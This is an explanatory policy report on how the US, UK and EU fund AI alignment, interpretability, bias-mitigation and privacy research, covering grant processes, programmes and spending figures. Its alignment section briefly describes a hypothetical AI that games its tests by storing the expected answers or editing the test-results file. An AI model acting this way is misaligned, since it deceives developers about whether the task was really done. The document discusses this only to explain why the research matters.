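# Public funding of AI safety research: how governments choose between alignment, interpretability, bias mitigation and privacy

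## The four research fields and what each tries to fix

Four fields have strong claims on public funding for research that aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems safe and trustworthy. Alignment researchers try to make a system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Interpretability researchers study how a system produces its outputs. Bias mitigation, also called fairness research, measures and reduces unjustified differences in how a system treats groups of people. Privacy-preserving methods let developers train or use a system without exposing personal data.

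All four problems arise from how developers build modern AI. Developers choose a scoring rule, supply many examples, and run a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the scores are high. They do not write the rules the system follows. The scoring rule may reward something other than what the developers wanted. Nobody can read the finished parameters the way a programmer reads code. Any prejudice that went into the examples remains in them, and the system may memorise some examples word for word.

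The four fields address different failures, so a grant that fixes one can leave the other three unchanged. For example, a hiring tool that treats every group alike may still leak applicants' records. An official dividing one budget among the fields also has no common unit for comparing harms such as leaked medical files, an unfair rejection, or a future system that its operators cannot control.

### Alignment

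Suppose a company trains a system to write programs that sort any list of numbers, and scores each program by the share of five test lists it sorts correctly. The system can see the tests, so it could write a program that simply stores the five correct answers and returns them. That program would get the same full marks as one that really sorts, and if it is easier to produce, training will tend to favour it. The system will then have learned to satisfy the scorer instead of doing the task, and the company won't be able to tell from the scores.

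A sixth test list would catch this trick, but not a system that edits the file of test results. A more capable system can also find gaps that its developers never thought of, so much of the concern in the field is about systems that do not exist yet. The UK AI Security Institute launched a grant fund, *The Alignment Project*, in 2025 on the grounds that future systems may otherwise operate in ways people cannot fully understand or control.

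*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 participants, uses two terms from systems engineering. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification and the system meet the needs of the people concerned. If the specification is "pass these five tests", the program with the stored answers passes verification but fails validation. The agenda defines alignment as making AI meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and describes current work as mostly concerned with behaviour. That leaves a gap, since a system can behave well throughout its tests for the wrong reason.

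Alignment is easy to confuse with robustness, which means reliability in unfamiliar conditions. A vision system that learned to drive in sunshine and fails in snow lacks robustness. The answer-storing program works reliably but does the wrong job, so its problem is alignment. The distinction matters when reading budget figures. *Trust Issues*, a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) analysis of grants from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), sorts projects into interpretability, fairness, privacy and "robustness/safety". It has no category for alignment, so readers cannot tell from its figures how much the NSF spends on alignment.

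### Interpretability

People use "interpretability" to mean two rather different things. One is explaining a single output to the person it affects. For example, if a bank's model refuses a loan, an analyst can change the inputs one at a time and might find that the model would have approved the application with £3,000 more in yearly income. This gives the applicant something to act on, and the analyst doesn't have to look inside the model. Older documents call this explainability.

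The other job is tracing the model's internal computation. A researcher records the model's internal values while it processes many applications and finds a pattern that appears whenever the applicant lives in certain postcodes. She then suppresses the pattern and runs the applications again. If some refusals turn into approvals, postcode was part of the computation. The explanation about income was true, since more income would have changed the outcome, but it left out the postcode.

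When policy writers speak of opening the "black box", they usually mean this second job. FAS's policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* compares it to an MRI scan and treats it as a subfield of AI safety. The earlier FAS analysis of NSF grants put both jobs into one category, along with new methods for training more readable models. A government that reports spending on "interpretability" may therefore have paid mostly for explanation tools, which would do little to find a hidden flaw in a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems).

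### Bias mitigation

Work on bias needs a measurement to start from, and US employment practice has a well-known one, the four-fifths rule. It divides the rate at which an employer selects applicants from each group by the highest rate for any group. Under the selection guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), federal agencies generally regard a result below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure disadvantages a group, whatever the employer intended.

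Suppose a résumé-screening system passes 120 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women. The selection rates are 60% and 45%, a ratio of 0.75, which is below the four-fifths threshold. If six more women had passed, their rate would have been 48% and the ratio 0.8.

A low ratio is not conclusive. If 12 of 20 men and 9 of 20 women are selected, the ratio is the same 0.75, but a gap of three people can easily arise by chance, and the guidelines make an exception for differences that are based on small numbers and are not statistically significant. A ratio above 0.8 can still count against the employer if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. An employer may also defend a procedure by validating it, for example by showing that its scores predict job performance. This is why the definition of the field includes the word "unjustified". Researchers have to distinguish differences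 that reflect the job from differences that reflect skewed training data. Much of the work FAS places in this field consists of developing better measures, less biased datasets, and techniques for "training out" known biases.

The official standing of the four-fifths rule is in doubt. The guidelines that contain it date from 1978, and the EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how existing civil rights law might apply to AI selection tools. According to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), the commission sent a final rule for White House review on 16 October 2026 that would withdraw the interpretive parts of the guidelines, probably including those on adverse impact. Its projected effective date is in January 2027. Employers would remain liable under the Civil Rights Act itself, and private plaintiffs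 could still sue. Some vendors' audits of AI hiring tools may also rely on the four-fifths ratio, so it could well remain in use even if it loses official backing.

### Privacy-preserving methods

A model trained on personal records can reveal them. Deleting the names first is weak protection, because an outsider can identify people by matching the remaining details against other sources. Differential privacy offers a firmer guarantee by setting a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output of a computation.

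Let x and y be two databases that differ in one person's record. Let M be a computation with some randomness in it, and S any set of outputs that M might give. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such x, y and S,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(y) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. When ε is close to 0, e^ε is close to 1, and an observer sees almost the same range of outputs whether or not a given person took part. At exactly 0, the output would reveal nothing about the data, so it would be useless. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) points out that the guarantee is a property of the algorithm, not the dataset. The algorithm must use randomness.

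Randomised response, an old survey technique, shows how this works. A researcher wants to know how many people have evaded tax. Each respondent flips a coin in private. On tails, he tells the truth. On heads, he flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. His answer is true with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. A tax evader says "yes" with probability 3/4 and an honest taxpayer does so with probability 1/4, so a "yes" doesn't prove that the respondent evaded tax. The ratio of the larger probability to the smaller is 3, and it is also 3 for "no" answers, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

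The researcher can still estimate the share of evaders. If the true share is p, the expected share of "yes" answers is 3p/4 + (1 − p)/4, or 1/4 + p/2. If 400 of 1,000 people say "yes", the estimate of p is 2 × 0.4 − 0.5, or 30%.

The coin flips that protect privacy also make the estimate less accurate. With 1,000 people, they alone will typically throw it off by almost three percentage points, and with 20 people by about 19. Each additional question also reduces privacy further. A second one under the same scheme brings the total ε to about 2.2, so whoever runs the survey has to limit the number of questions.

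Differential privacy does not protect people from every harm that data analysis can cause. If a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may raise premiums for all smokers, including those who took no part in the study. Differential privacy does not prevent this, because the finding does not depend on any one person's record.

Two other methods protect data at an earlier stage. Federated learning leaves the records where they are. For example, each hospital trains the model on its own patients' records and sends back only the changes to the parameters. Secure computation uses cryptography to let several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Neither method limits what someone could learn about the data from the finished result, so a developer may also want to use differential privacy.

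NIST, the US standards agency, calls one of these tools, differential privacy, relatively mature. It notes that large technology companies and the Census Bureau already use it, but says there is a lack of standards for judging vendors' claims. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's guidance on that problem. Governments can therefore fund privacy standards and adoption as well as new mathematics.

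### Trustworthy AI, AI safety and AI security

Governments seldom budget for these four fields by name. They use umbrella terms, and the terms cover different ground.

"Trustworthy AI" is the broadest term. The NIST definition that FAS quotes covers systems that are valid and reliable, safe, secure, accountable, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair. It more or less names interpretability, privacy and bias mitigation, but not alignment, so researchers who want funding for alignment have to argue that it belongs under "safe" or "reliable".

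"AI safety" is harder to define. Song and colleagues describe safe AI as trustworthy, reliable and secure, which sounds just as broad, but they concentrate on general-purpose systems, such as chat models and agents that can carry out many kinds of task. A narrow tool that ranks résumés, which is what bias studies typically examine, is at best marginal to that agenda. Song and colleagues also warn that different authors' definitions differ, and they claim no special authority for their own.

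"AI security" can be narrower still. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025).

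Accounts differ on how much changed. Ian Hogarth, chair of the UK AI Security Institute, said that its focus had been on security from the start. Kyle insisted that its work "won't change", though his own department's press release called the move a "reset" (DSIT, 2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. In the same period, the UK AI Security Institute and its partners awarded over £27 million to more than 60 alignment projects in the first round of their fund. The focus on "security" evidently included alignment but not bias, though the ordinary meaning of the word doesn't require that.

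Labels have this effect because they enter the budget process early. FAS describes the US process in its case for interpretability. A White House council names a field as a "strategic priority" in the national AI research plan. The budget office can then instruct agencies to match their plans to the listed priorities. The agencies base their requests to Congress on those plans, and grants follow if Congress appropriates the money. Fields that aren't listed have to seek funding another way.

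Researchers can present the same project on hidden patterns in a model as trustworthy AI, safety or security by changing the first paragraph of the application. This makes spending counts less reliable than they look. FAS classified NSF grants by their titles and abstracts, so a change in how people write abstracts could look like a change in what the government funds.

### Where the fields help one another and where they compete

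Interpretability has the most to offer the other three fields. One project FAS gives as an example would study which features of a résumé raise or lower its score in a ranking algorithm. If the four-fifths ratio shows an employer that women pass less often, such a study could show that the system marks down gaps in employment, and the employer can then decide whether to keep that penalty. In privacy, current methods for making a model forget a memorised secret tend to damage its other abilities. FAS suggests that a better understanding of how models store knowledge could help developers avoid this damage. For alignment, looking inside a program-writing model might show whether it sorts or has stored the answers.

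Privacy and fairness can conflict. Calculating a four-fifths ratio requires records of applicants' sex or race, which are the kind of data privacy methods exist to protect. Differential privacy also hides the contribution of small groups by design, a difficulty that the University of Washington's *Lecture 26* describes as very hard. For a group of 20, randomised response gives a typical error of about 19 percentage points, which is larger than the 15-point gap between men and women in the hiring example. The conflict is milder, though still present, when a trusted body holds the true records, because such methods need much less noise.

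The fields draw on the same budget even when they help one another. A grant for studying the internal workings of a large language model may eventually produce a tool for finding bias, but in the year of the award that money cannot also fund a study of hiring software.

The economic concept of a public good can help an official compare such grants. A public good benefits people who did not pay for it, so private buyers purchase too little of it. A published method for catching systems that game their tests would be a public good because every developer could use it, while whoever paid for it would collect only a fraction of the value. FAS thinks industry may under-invest in many lines of trustworthy-AI research, and the case for putting alignment and interpretability first depends heavily on that claim. The claim probably does not hold for all safety work. Song and colleagues point out that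 Boeing and Airbus, though fierce competitors, cooperate on safety information because an accident hurts them both, and see room for similar sharing among AI developers.

Additionality is the research that would not have happened without a grant. If a laboratory would have spent £700,000 on a project anyway, a £1 million grant that lets it move its own money elsewhere adds only £300,000 of that research. A project can be a perfect public good and still have low additionality, because a charity or a company would have paid for it. The Alignment Project's backers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as well as several public bodies. It is hard to tell from outside how much the public money added, because that depends on what the companies would have funded alone.

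## How a government decides which AI research to pay for

How public money is split among alignment, interpretability, bias mitigation and privacy usually depends on many small decisions by different people, most of whom have other concerns, such as the deficit or competition with China. Officials rarely divide a single budget among the four fields.

A government usually decides which AI research to fund in several steps. It publishes a national strategy and sets a budget. An agency then designs a programme, issues a call for proposals, selects among the applicants and makes awards. Priorities can change at every step.

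### From strategy to award

In the United States, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. According to the American Institute of Physics, the plan listed "fundamental advancements" in interpretability, control and robustness as priorities for a later research strategy. The president and his advisers set these priorities, and they can add or drop a field without asking anyone.

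The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) send agencies a joint memo each year on research priorities for the budget. In July 2026, OSTP announced the memo for fiscal year 2028 and told agencies to build the guidance into their budget requests and submit an action plan within 90 days. OMB can cut or increase any request before the president sends the budget to Congress.

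Congress then appropriates the money. It doesn't have to follow the request, and it can attach instructions. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a policy memo for FAS, Kraprayoon (2025) suggests that Congress use the report on the National Science Foundation (NSF) funding bill to press for faster grants in priority areas. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so the president's opponents will decide on his 2028 request.

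Congress gives the NSF most of its money in broad accounts, so the agency's managers decide how much goes to AI and which programmes to open. A programme officer writes the call for proposals, and the umbrella term in its title can include or exclude a field. Reviewers then score the applications, but they can only choose among the ones they receive. If nobody good applies to work on privacy, the agency will fund no privacy research, even if its strategy calls for it.

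A government can cancel a grant after awarding it. In April 2025 the NSF cancelled active grants that it considered inconsistent with its new priorities, including grants for work on diversity and misinformation. That August, an executive order required agencies to have senior political appointees review new calls for proposals and new awards.

The process is also slow. Fiscal year 2028 begins in October 2027, fifteen months after the memo. If the NSF then takes three months to publish a call, gives applicants three months to write and takes six more to decide, the first researchers would start work in October 2028. Agencies can move sooner by redirecting money they already have. Kraprayoon thinks they could shift 5–10% of existing AI research funds to security and assurance under current law, though they would have to start on a smaller scale.

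In Britain, a government with a majority in the House of Commons can normally pass its budget as written, so most of the bargaining happens earlier, between the Treasury and the departments.

### Peer-reviewed grants at the US National Science Foundation

The NSF pays for a large share of American academic computer science, mostly through peer review. A researcher proposes a project, and a programme officer, usually a scientist, sends the proposal to outside experts, normally at least three. They judge its intellectual merit and its wider benefits to society. The officer weighs the reviews and recommends an award or a rejection to a senior manager. The agency tries to answer within six months.

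Nobody in this process has the job of balancing the four fields. A panel that receives thirty good proposals on fairness and two on alignment will probably fund more fairness research, even if every panellist thinks alignment is neglected.

The National AI R&D Strategic Plan could in principle correct this. The Obama administration published the first version in 2016 with seven strategies, and the Trump administration added an eighth, on partnerships between government and business, in 2019, according to FedManager's *White House Updates AI Strategy*. The Center for Data Innovation's *Updated R&D Strategic Plan Strengthens Federal Commitment to AI* (2019) welcomed the update as guidance for the agencies that fund research. The Biden administration added a ninth strategy, on international collaboration, in 2023.

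NITRD's *2020–2024 Progress Report*, from the office that coordinates federal computing research, lists all nine strategies in the plan. Strategy 1 calls for long-term investment in "fundamental and responsible AI research", strategy 3 covers the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI, and strategy 4 covers safety and security. Researchers could justify a fairness project under strategy 3, an alignment project under strategy 4, and almost any project under strategy 1. Three administrations, spanning both parties, kept the existing headings and added new ones. Adding headings without removing any doesn't help an agency decide what to give up, so the plan was probably more useful for justifying choices than for making them.

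On 29 April 2025, under the second Trump administration, NITRD's coordination office asked the public how to rewrite the "previous administration's" plan to secure America's position as the leader in AI. The new plan would cover three to five years, according to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*, and the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) also called for one. The new plan seems not to have appeared by August 2026, when *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) said that OSTP "still owes an AI plan", possibly this one.

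The annual budget memo has partly filled the gap. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) describes it as the document that sets research priorities for 2028, and Edwards (2026), in *White House OSTP Report Offers Recommendations to Revitalize R&D Enterprise*, counts nine priority areas in the memo. AI is central to the report that OSTP published with the memo, but mainly as a tool. The report's flagship, the Genesis Mission, aims to double the productivity of American research by using AI. This goal is different from making AI systems safe, and the two may well compete for the same researchers and computers. Interpretability received a favourable mention in 2025, but a mention does not commit funding.

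OSTP also wants to change how agencies choose what to fund. Its report criticises "slow consensus peer review", favours individual scientists over established institutions, and supports new organisations modelled on the defence research agency DARPA. The Atlantic Council's *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?* (2026) warns that the report and memo could change which scientists and projects the government funds.

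Under two existing NSF schemes, EAGER and RAPID, programme officers can approve small grants without outside reviewers. Kraprayoon wants the NSF to use these schemes for AI security and to recruit early-career researchers on fixed-term fellowships to run them. He estimates that the fellowship, including its grants and support for young researchers, would cost about $40 million a year. In support, he cites a finding that more than 10% of projects under an earlier scheme of this kind were linked to "transformative research results". He gives no equivalent rate for ordinary grants, so the figure isn't evidence that the quick grants did better.

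### A directed programme: ARIA's Safeguarded AI

In a different method, which DARPA made famous, one official chooses a technical goal and then finds teams to reach it. Britain set up the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) along similar lines in 2023. Its main AI safety programme, Safeguarded AI, has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*.

David Dalrymple, who launched the programme in 2024 as its director, wanted mathematical guarantees about what an AI system would do, whereas most developers rely on testing. Suppose an AI system is going to control part of a power grid. Engineers first write a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the grid behaves, including what they are unsure about. They then write a specification, for example that the chance of a blackout in any year must stay below one in a thousand. The AI system has to supply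 a controller and a proof certificate, which is an argument that the controller meets the specification in that world model. Finding the proof may be very hard, but a simple program can check it, and the controller is switched on only if the proof passes.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. If the engineers forget to include the fact that ice can bring down power lines, ice can still cause a blackout even though the proof is valid. Much of the early money therefore went to theorists who study how to describe uncertain systems precisely. Their task was to define the languages in which people, and later AI systems, could write world models, specifications and certificates.

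ARIA has funded some work that an ordinary panel might have refused. Its theory teams include independent researchers with no university post, and one project is titled "Philosophical Applied Category Theory". Category theory is an abstract branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. A reviewer of machine-learning proposals could reasonably ask what this had to do with safe AI, but the programme director could answer that it was needed for the world models and fund it.

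ARIA has since changed the programme considerably. It launched with three parts, mathematical tools, machine learning and applications, but ARIA now lists only tooling and applications. The programme's stated aim is to use "fleets of AI agents" to model and verify critical computer systems and the machines they control, and the funding currently open is for cybersecurity. The description of the theory teams' work is closer to the original purpose, as it still mentions "Safeguarded AI systems" to be verified later.

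ARIA's emphasis has moved from proving that an AI system is safe to using AI systems to prove that other things are safe. This could do a lot for security but is less closely related to alignment. One plausible reason for the change is that commercial models became good enough at mathematics and programming that ARIA had less need to develop its own. ARIA also lists several theory teams as closed, including Ohad Kammar's at Edinburgh and Vanessa Kosoy's project on the learning theory of AI safety, though this may only mean that their contracts ended as planned. Other teams, such as Alessandro Abate's at Oxford, remain active.

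### A pooled fund: UK AISI's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) mixes the two methods. It chooses the subject, as a programme director would, then invites researchers to propose their own projects. It also raises money from other governments, charities and companies.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 as a £15 million fund, with a deadline of 10 September. The official listing included two main questions: how to design AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions, and how to stop a system from carrying out such actions even when it attempts them, a problem researchers call control. Most grants were to be between £50,000 and £1 million, and applicants could also receive computing time.

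The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes the selection. Applicants began with a short expression of interest, which allowed up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned results and 200 on the budget. Assessors asked five questions about it:

- Is it relevant to the fund's research priorities?
- Is it feasible in the time and with the money requested?
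- Is it innovative, going beyond small improvements to existing work?
- Is it actionable, with results that developers or regulators could use?
- Are the team and its resources likely to deliver?

None of the questions is about additionality, which is whether the research would happen without the funding. UK AISI does consider this for its Challenge Fund, which gives up to £200,000 per project for work on AI safety and security. The institute asks for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. The omission matters more for the Alignment Project, because its grants are larger and companies and charities already pay for alignment research.

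Each shortlisted team then spent four weeks improving its proposal with help from an expert, called a research sponsor. A panel independent of the sponsors made the final assessment. This separation is sensible because someone who has spent a month improving a proposal will probably want it to win.

*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101, about one in eight, and funded 60, so assessors made most of the rejections at the first stage, on the basis of a few pages. The published timetable allowed one week for that stage, which would have meant assessing more than 100 applications a day. An earlier UK AISI scheme, on the resilience of infrastructure and public systems, was about as competitive, with over 300 applications for 20 awards, according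 to UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience*.

The government announced the awards on 20 February 2026. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports awards to 60 projects in eight countries and says that new contributions, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, had raised the available funding to £27 million. The fund's website later described the £27 million as already awarded, to "over 60" projects. That would make the average grant about £450,000, or less if some of the money was still unspent in February.

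"Pooled" is also a slightly misleading word for this money, because the funders share an application process more than a budget. Each funder may score applications by its own criteria, and the AI Security Institute's *How to apply* says that funders other than the British government may issue their own contracts. For example, a research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute pays for the four Canadian projects. Two of them are at Amii, an institute in Alberta, and Amii (2026) reports that each will receive $165,000 for a year, with an option to extend for another.

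The fund's advisory board includes Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln. Its other members are Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind and Marcelo Mattar of New York University. One of the first grants went to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded. Nothing suggests that he took part in that decision, but the application guidance contains no rule on when an adviser must stand aside. A published rule would help, because in a field this small the best judges will often also be the strongest applicants.

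Both February announcements promised a second round in the summer of 2026. By August, the UK AI Security Institute had written on the fund's website that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It gave no reason for the change, but said it expected to run other academic grant programmes. No second round appears to have opened since.

Funding for the institute has nevertheless grown under Andy Burnham's government, which followed Keir Starmer's. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published in October, promised UK AISI an additional £120 million, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports the same sum in the Budget. The Treasury says the money is for testing AI systems, research and technical standards. UK AISI could presumably spend some of it on another round of alignment grants, but the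 Treasury has not told it to. A larger institute that does more of its own testing is much less useful to researchers outside government than a fund they can apply to.

### Topics fixed in advance: the EU's Horizon Europe

The European Union settles its topics much earlier. Horizon Europe, its research programme for 2021 to 2027, works from published plans. The European Commission prepares a strategic plan and then a work programme, usually for two years, which lists each topic with its budget, deadline and expected results. A committee of officials from the member states votes on the draft.

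Applicants bid for a particular topic, normally as a consortium with members in at least three countries. At least three outside experts score each proposal for excellence, impact and the quality of its plan. The Commission then funds proposals from the top of the ranking until the topic's money runs out. It has five months from the deadline to tell applicants the result and eight to sign the grants.

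This helped bias researchers, who competed only with one another for money under the 2021–2022 work programme's topic "Tackling gender, race and other biases in AI". One of the winners, a consortium called FINDHR, studied discrimination in hiring algorithms. Its members never had to persuade a panel that biased hiring mattered more than, for example, deceptive chatbots, because officials had already decided to fund bias research when they wrote the topic.

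The drawback is that officials have to guess what will matter. The Commission adopted the programme in June 2021, and FINDHR began work in late 2022, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anyone with a new idea about chat models then had to find a topic it would fit, or wait. The Commission can amend a work programme, but generally has to go back to the committee. Horizon Europe also funds other ideas through the European Research Council, which lets researchers choose their own subjects and selects proposals by peer review.

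### How the four routes compare

| Route | Who fixes the topic | Who picks the winners | From deadline to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF peer review | Researchers, within broad calls | Programme officers, advised by outside reviewers | About six months |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | The programme director | The programme director, with ARIA's approval | Varies by call |
| Alignment Project | UK AISI | An expert panel and the individual funders | Up to ten weeks planned; over five months to the public announcement |
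| Horizon Europe | The Commission and member states | Outside experts, by score | Up to five months |

The last column understates how much the routes differ in speed. Horizon Europe and the NSF look about equally quick there, but a researcher with a new idea can submit it to the NSF under a broad call, while under Horizon Europe she may first have to wait a year or two for a suitable topic. The Alignment Project went from launch to announced awards in under seven months. UK AISI could also stop it quickly, and researchers who had planned for a second round had a few months' notice at best. Topics in a European work programme take longer to appear, but applicants can rely on them.

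Slow funding decisions affect some fields more than others. A team studying bias in recruitment may need several years of access to employers' records, so it benefits when the funding topic stays the same. Alignment researchers study models that companies replace within months. If their grant takes two years to arrive, they may be studying a model that is no longer in use.

Peer review is known to handle unusual ideas poorly. Suppose three reviewers score proposals out of 5. One proposal gets 5, 2 and 2, for an average of 3. Another gets 3.5 from everyone and wins, though nobody is excited about it. A director like ARIA's can back the first proposal because he needs to convince far fewer people. But he can also spend £59 million on a mistaken idea over several years, with no panel to outvote him. A country can reasonably take that risk with one programme, but not with its whole research budget.

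The Alignment Project attracted people from outside the field. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT won a grant to apply the economics of incentives and information to AI. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford won another to make the outcome of training more predictable. These approaches are new to alignment, but the professors behind them are eminent. UK AISI asked applicants for a track record, and it pays grants monthly in arrears except in special cases. A university can easily cover salaries until the money arrives, but an unknown researcher working alone might struggle.

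UK AISI probably has the most relevant expertise for choosing alignment projects, because its own staff work on the subject. NSF programme officers and European evaluators cover a much wider range of subjects and depend more on whichever reviewers agree to take part. But specialists are poorly placed to judge whether their own field deserves the money, and an alignment panel is unlikely to conclude that the funds should go to privacy.

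Government institutes are also the most exposed to politics. The UK AI Security Institute is a directorate of a government department, so ministers can change its remit directly, as they did in 2025 when they dropped bias from it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) assesses new AI models for the government. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) found in November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its staff were reporting to the White House. A body in that position would be poorly suited to managing grants meant to produce public knowledge.

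ARIA has more protection. Ministers set its budget, but the 2022 Act that created it lets them direct its work only on grounds of national security. Horizon Europe is hard for any single government to redirect because many others have a vote. The NSF proved less safe than it had looked. Outside reviewers advised on its grants and its strategic plan barely changed from one president to the next, but the grant cancellations of 2025 showed that peer review protects a proposal while the agency is choosing and does little for it afterwards.

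### Whether expert priority lists move money

Researchers have tried to influence these decisions by agreeing on what governments should fund, as participants in the Singapore conference did in 2025. Kraprayoon claims "substantial expert consensus" on priorities in AI security and assurance, and groups them under three problems. Scientists can't predict what abilities and behaviour will emerge as models grow. Companies need to protect their models and data centres from theft and sabotage. Large numbers of AI agents may interact in ways that nobody monitors. He asked OSTP and the NSF to include these priorities in the national plan and publish a yearly survey of progress.

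His memo appeared in June 2025, and the AI Action Plan, which called for work on interpretability, control and robustness, followed in July. The lists overlap, but the timing is weak evidence of influence, because OSTP had just finished a month of public consultation and many other people were asking for similar things. More than a year later, the effect on budgets is hard to find. Officials at the top of the budget process can endorse a list like this without committing any money, and OMB, Congress and the agencies can all ignore it afterwards.

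The Alignment Project is a better example of using a list of research priorities to direct money. UK AISI published the list together with the fund, and assessors scored each applicant on relevance to it. The list worked because the people who wrote it also ran the fund. But it could only affect which alignment and control projects got money, because UK AISI had chosen the field before anyone applied.

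Expert lists of research priorities might have more effect if they included costs. Specialists can easily agree that twenty topics are important, but a budget official with money for only eight needs to know which ones to cut. Neither Kraprayoon's priorities nor the Singapore agenda divides a fixed sum among alignment, interpretability, bias mitigation and privacy.

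## What governments spend on each field

The US government publishes totals for AI research but does not divide them among alignment, interpretability, bias mitigation and privacy. Getting a figure for one field means reading the grants and sorting them. FAS did this for a sample of NSF grants from 2018 to 2022, and nobody appears to have published a comparable count since. The FAS count is the best evidence on how the money is divided, but its sample ends in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

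### The count of NSF grants

FAS searched the NSF's public database for awards from its computing directorate that matched terms such as "machine learning" or "computer vision". This returned about 1,000 grants a year, many of them not really about AI. FAS drew 100 at random from each of the five years and sorted the 500 by hand, reading only titles and abstracts. It excluded the grants that were not about AI and assigned the rest to a field of trustworthy AI, to "capabilities" (making systems better at their tasks), or to applications of AI in other subjects, such as climatology. It then calculated each group's share of the money.

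In a typical year, about 10–15% of AI funding went to trustworthy AI. Robustness received about 6%, and interpretability and fairness about 2% each. These shares count each grant once, by its main purpose. Including grants with trustworthy AI as a second or third aim raises the total to roughly 18%.

Privacy was the only field in which FAS found a trend. In its summary, FAS reports that privacy's share of AI funding rose from 0.1% to about 5%, but in the body of the analysis it reports a rise from under 1% in 2018 to over 6% in 2022. FAS does not explain why the end figures differ.

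The yearly figures are too noisy to show much about trends. Suppose that 60 of a year's 100 sampled grants were about AI. A field with 2% of AI grants would usually appear in the sample as one or two grants. Even if the NSF funded the same share every year, the sample would include none of the field's grants in about three years out of ten. In about one year out of eight, it would include three or more, and the field's share would appear to be at least 5%.

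Because FAS measured money, one large award can also distort a year's figures. If 59 grants are worth $500,000 each and one is worth $3 million, the large grant accounts for 9% of the total. An average grant would be 1.7% of a sample of 60, so the 0.1% for privacy in 2018 probably represents one very small award. The rise in privacy funding may be real, but it is based on a handful of grants. FAS also found no trend in trustworthy AI as a whole or in its other fields, although those fields must together have lost about five points if privacy gained five and the total stayed level.

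Combining the five years makes the estimate more reliable. On the same assumption, there would be 300 AI grants in total, and 2% of those is six. The true share could still easily be anywhere from 1% to 4%, so there are too few grants to tell whether interpretability or fairness received more. Robustness, with about 18 grants, probably received more than either.

The National Science Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of its 2026 budget request, puts the computing directorate's AI funding at $342 million for fiscal year 2024. As a very rough estimate, if the old shares still held, interpretability and fairness would each have received about $7 million that year, robustness about $21 million, and privacy between $17 million and $21 million. The count includes no figure for alignment.

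### Total federal spending on AI research

The Atlantic Council's *AI innovation* puts federal funding for AI research at around $3.3 billion a year and describes it as level over the past four years. This fits the older official figures on NITRD's spending dashboard, which shows $3.12 billion in actual spending for 2023, $2.98 billion enacted by Congress for 2024 and $3.32 billion requested by the president for 2025. These three figures don't form a reliable trend because each measures a different stage of the budget process.

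The newer figures in the National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026) are higher, totalling $3.9 billion for 2024. They cover "core" AI research and, listed separately, AI work inside other programmes, such as robotics or data management.

| | 2024, actual | 2025, estimated | 2026, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core AI research | $2.24bn | $2.36bn | $1.83bn |
| AI work within other programmes | $1.67bn | $1.83bn | $0.99bn |
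| Total | $3.91bn | $4.19bn | $2.82bn |
| Total without the defence department | $3.11bn | $3.34bn | $2.19bn |

The last row may reconcile the two accounts. NITRD describes the dashboard as covering nondefence research, and the newer total for 2025 is also about $3.3 billion without the defence department. The match could be partly coincidence, because the dashboard's list of agencies includes several defence bodies. Still, the Atlantic Council's plateau seems about right for civilian research and too low for the whole government.

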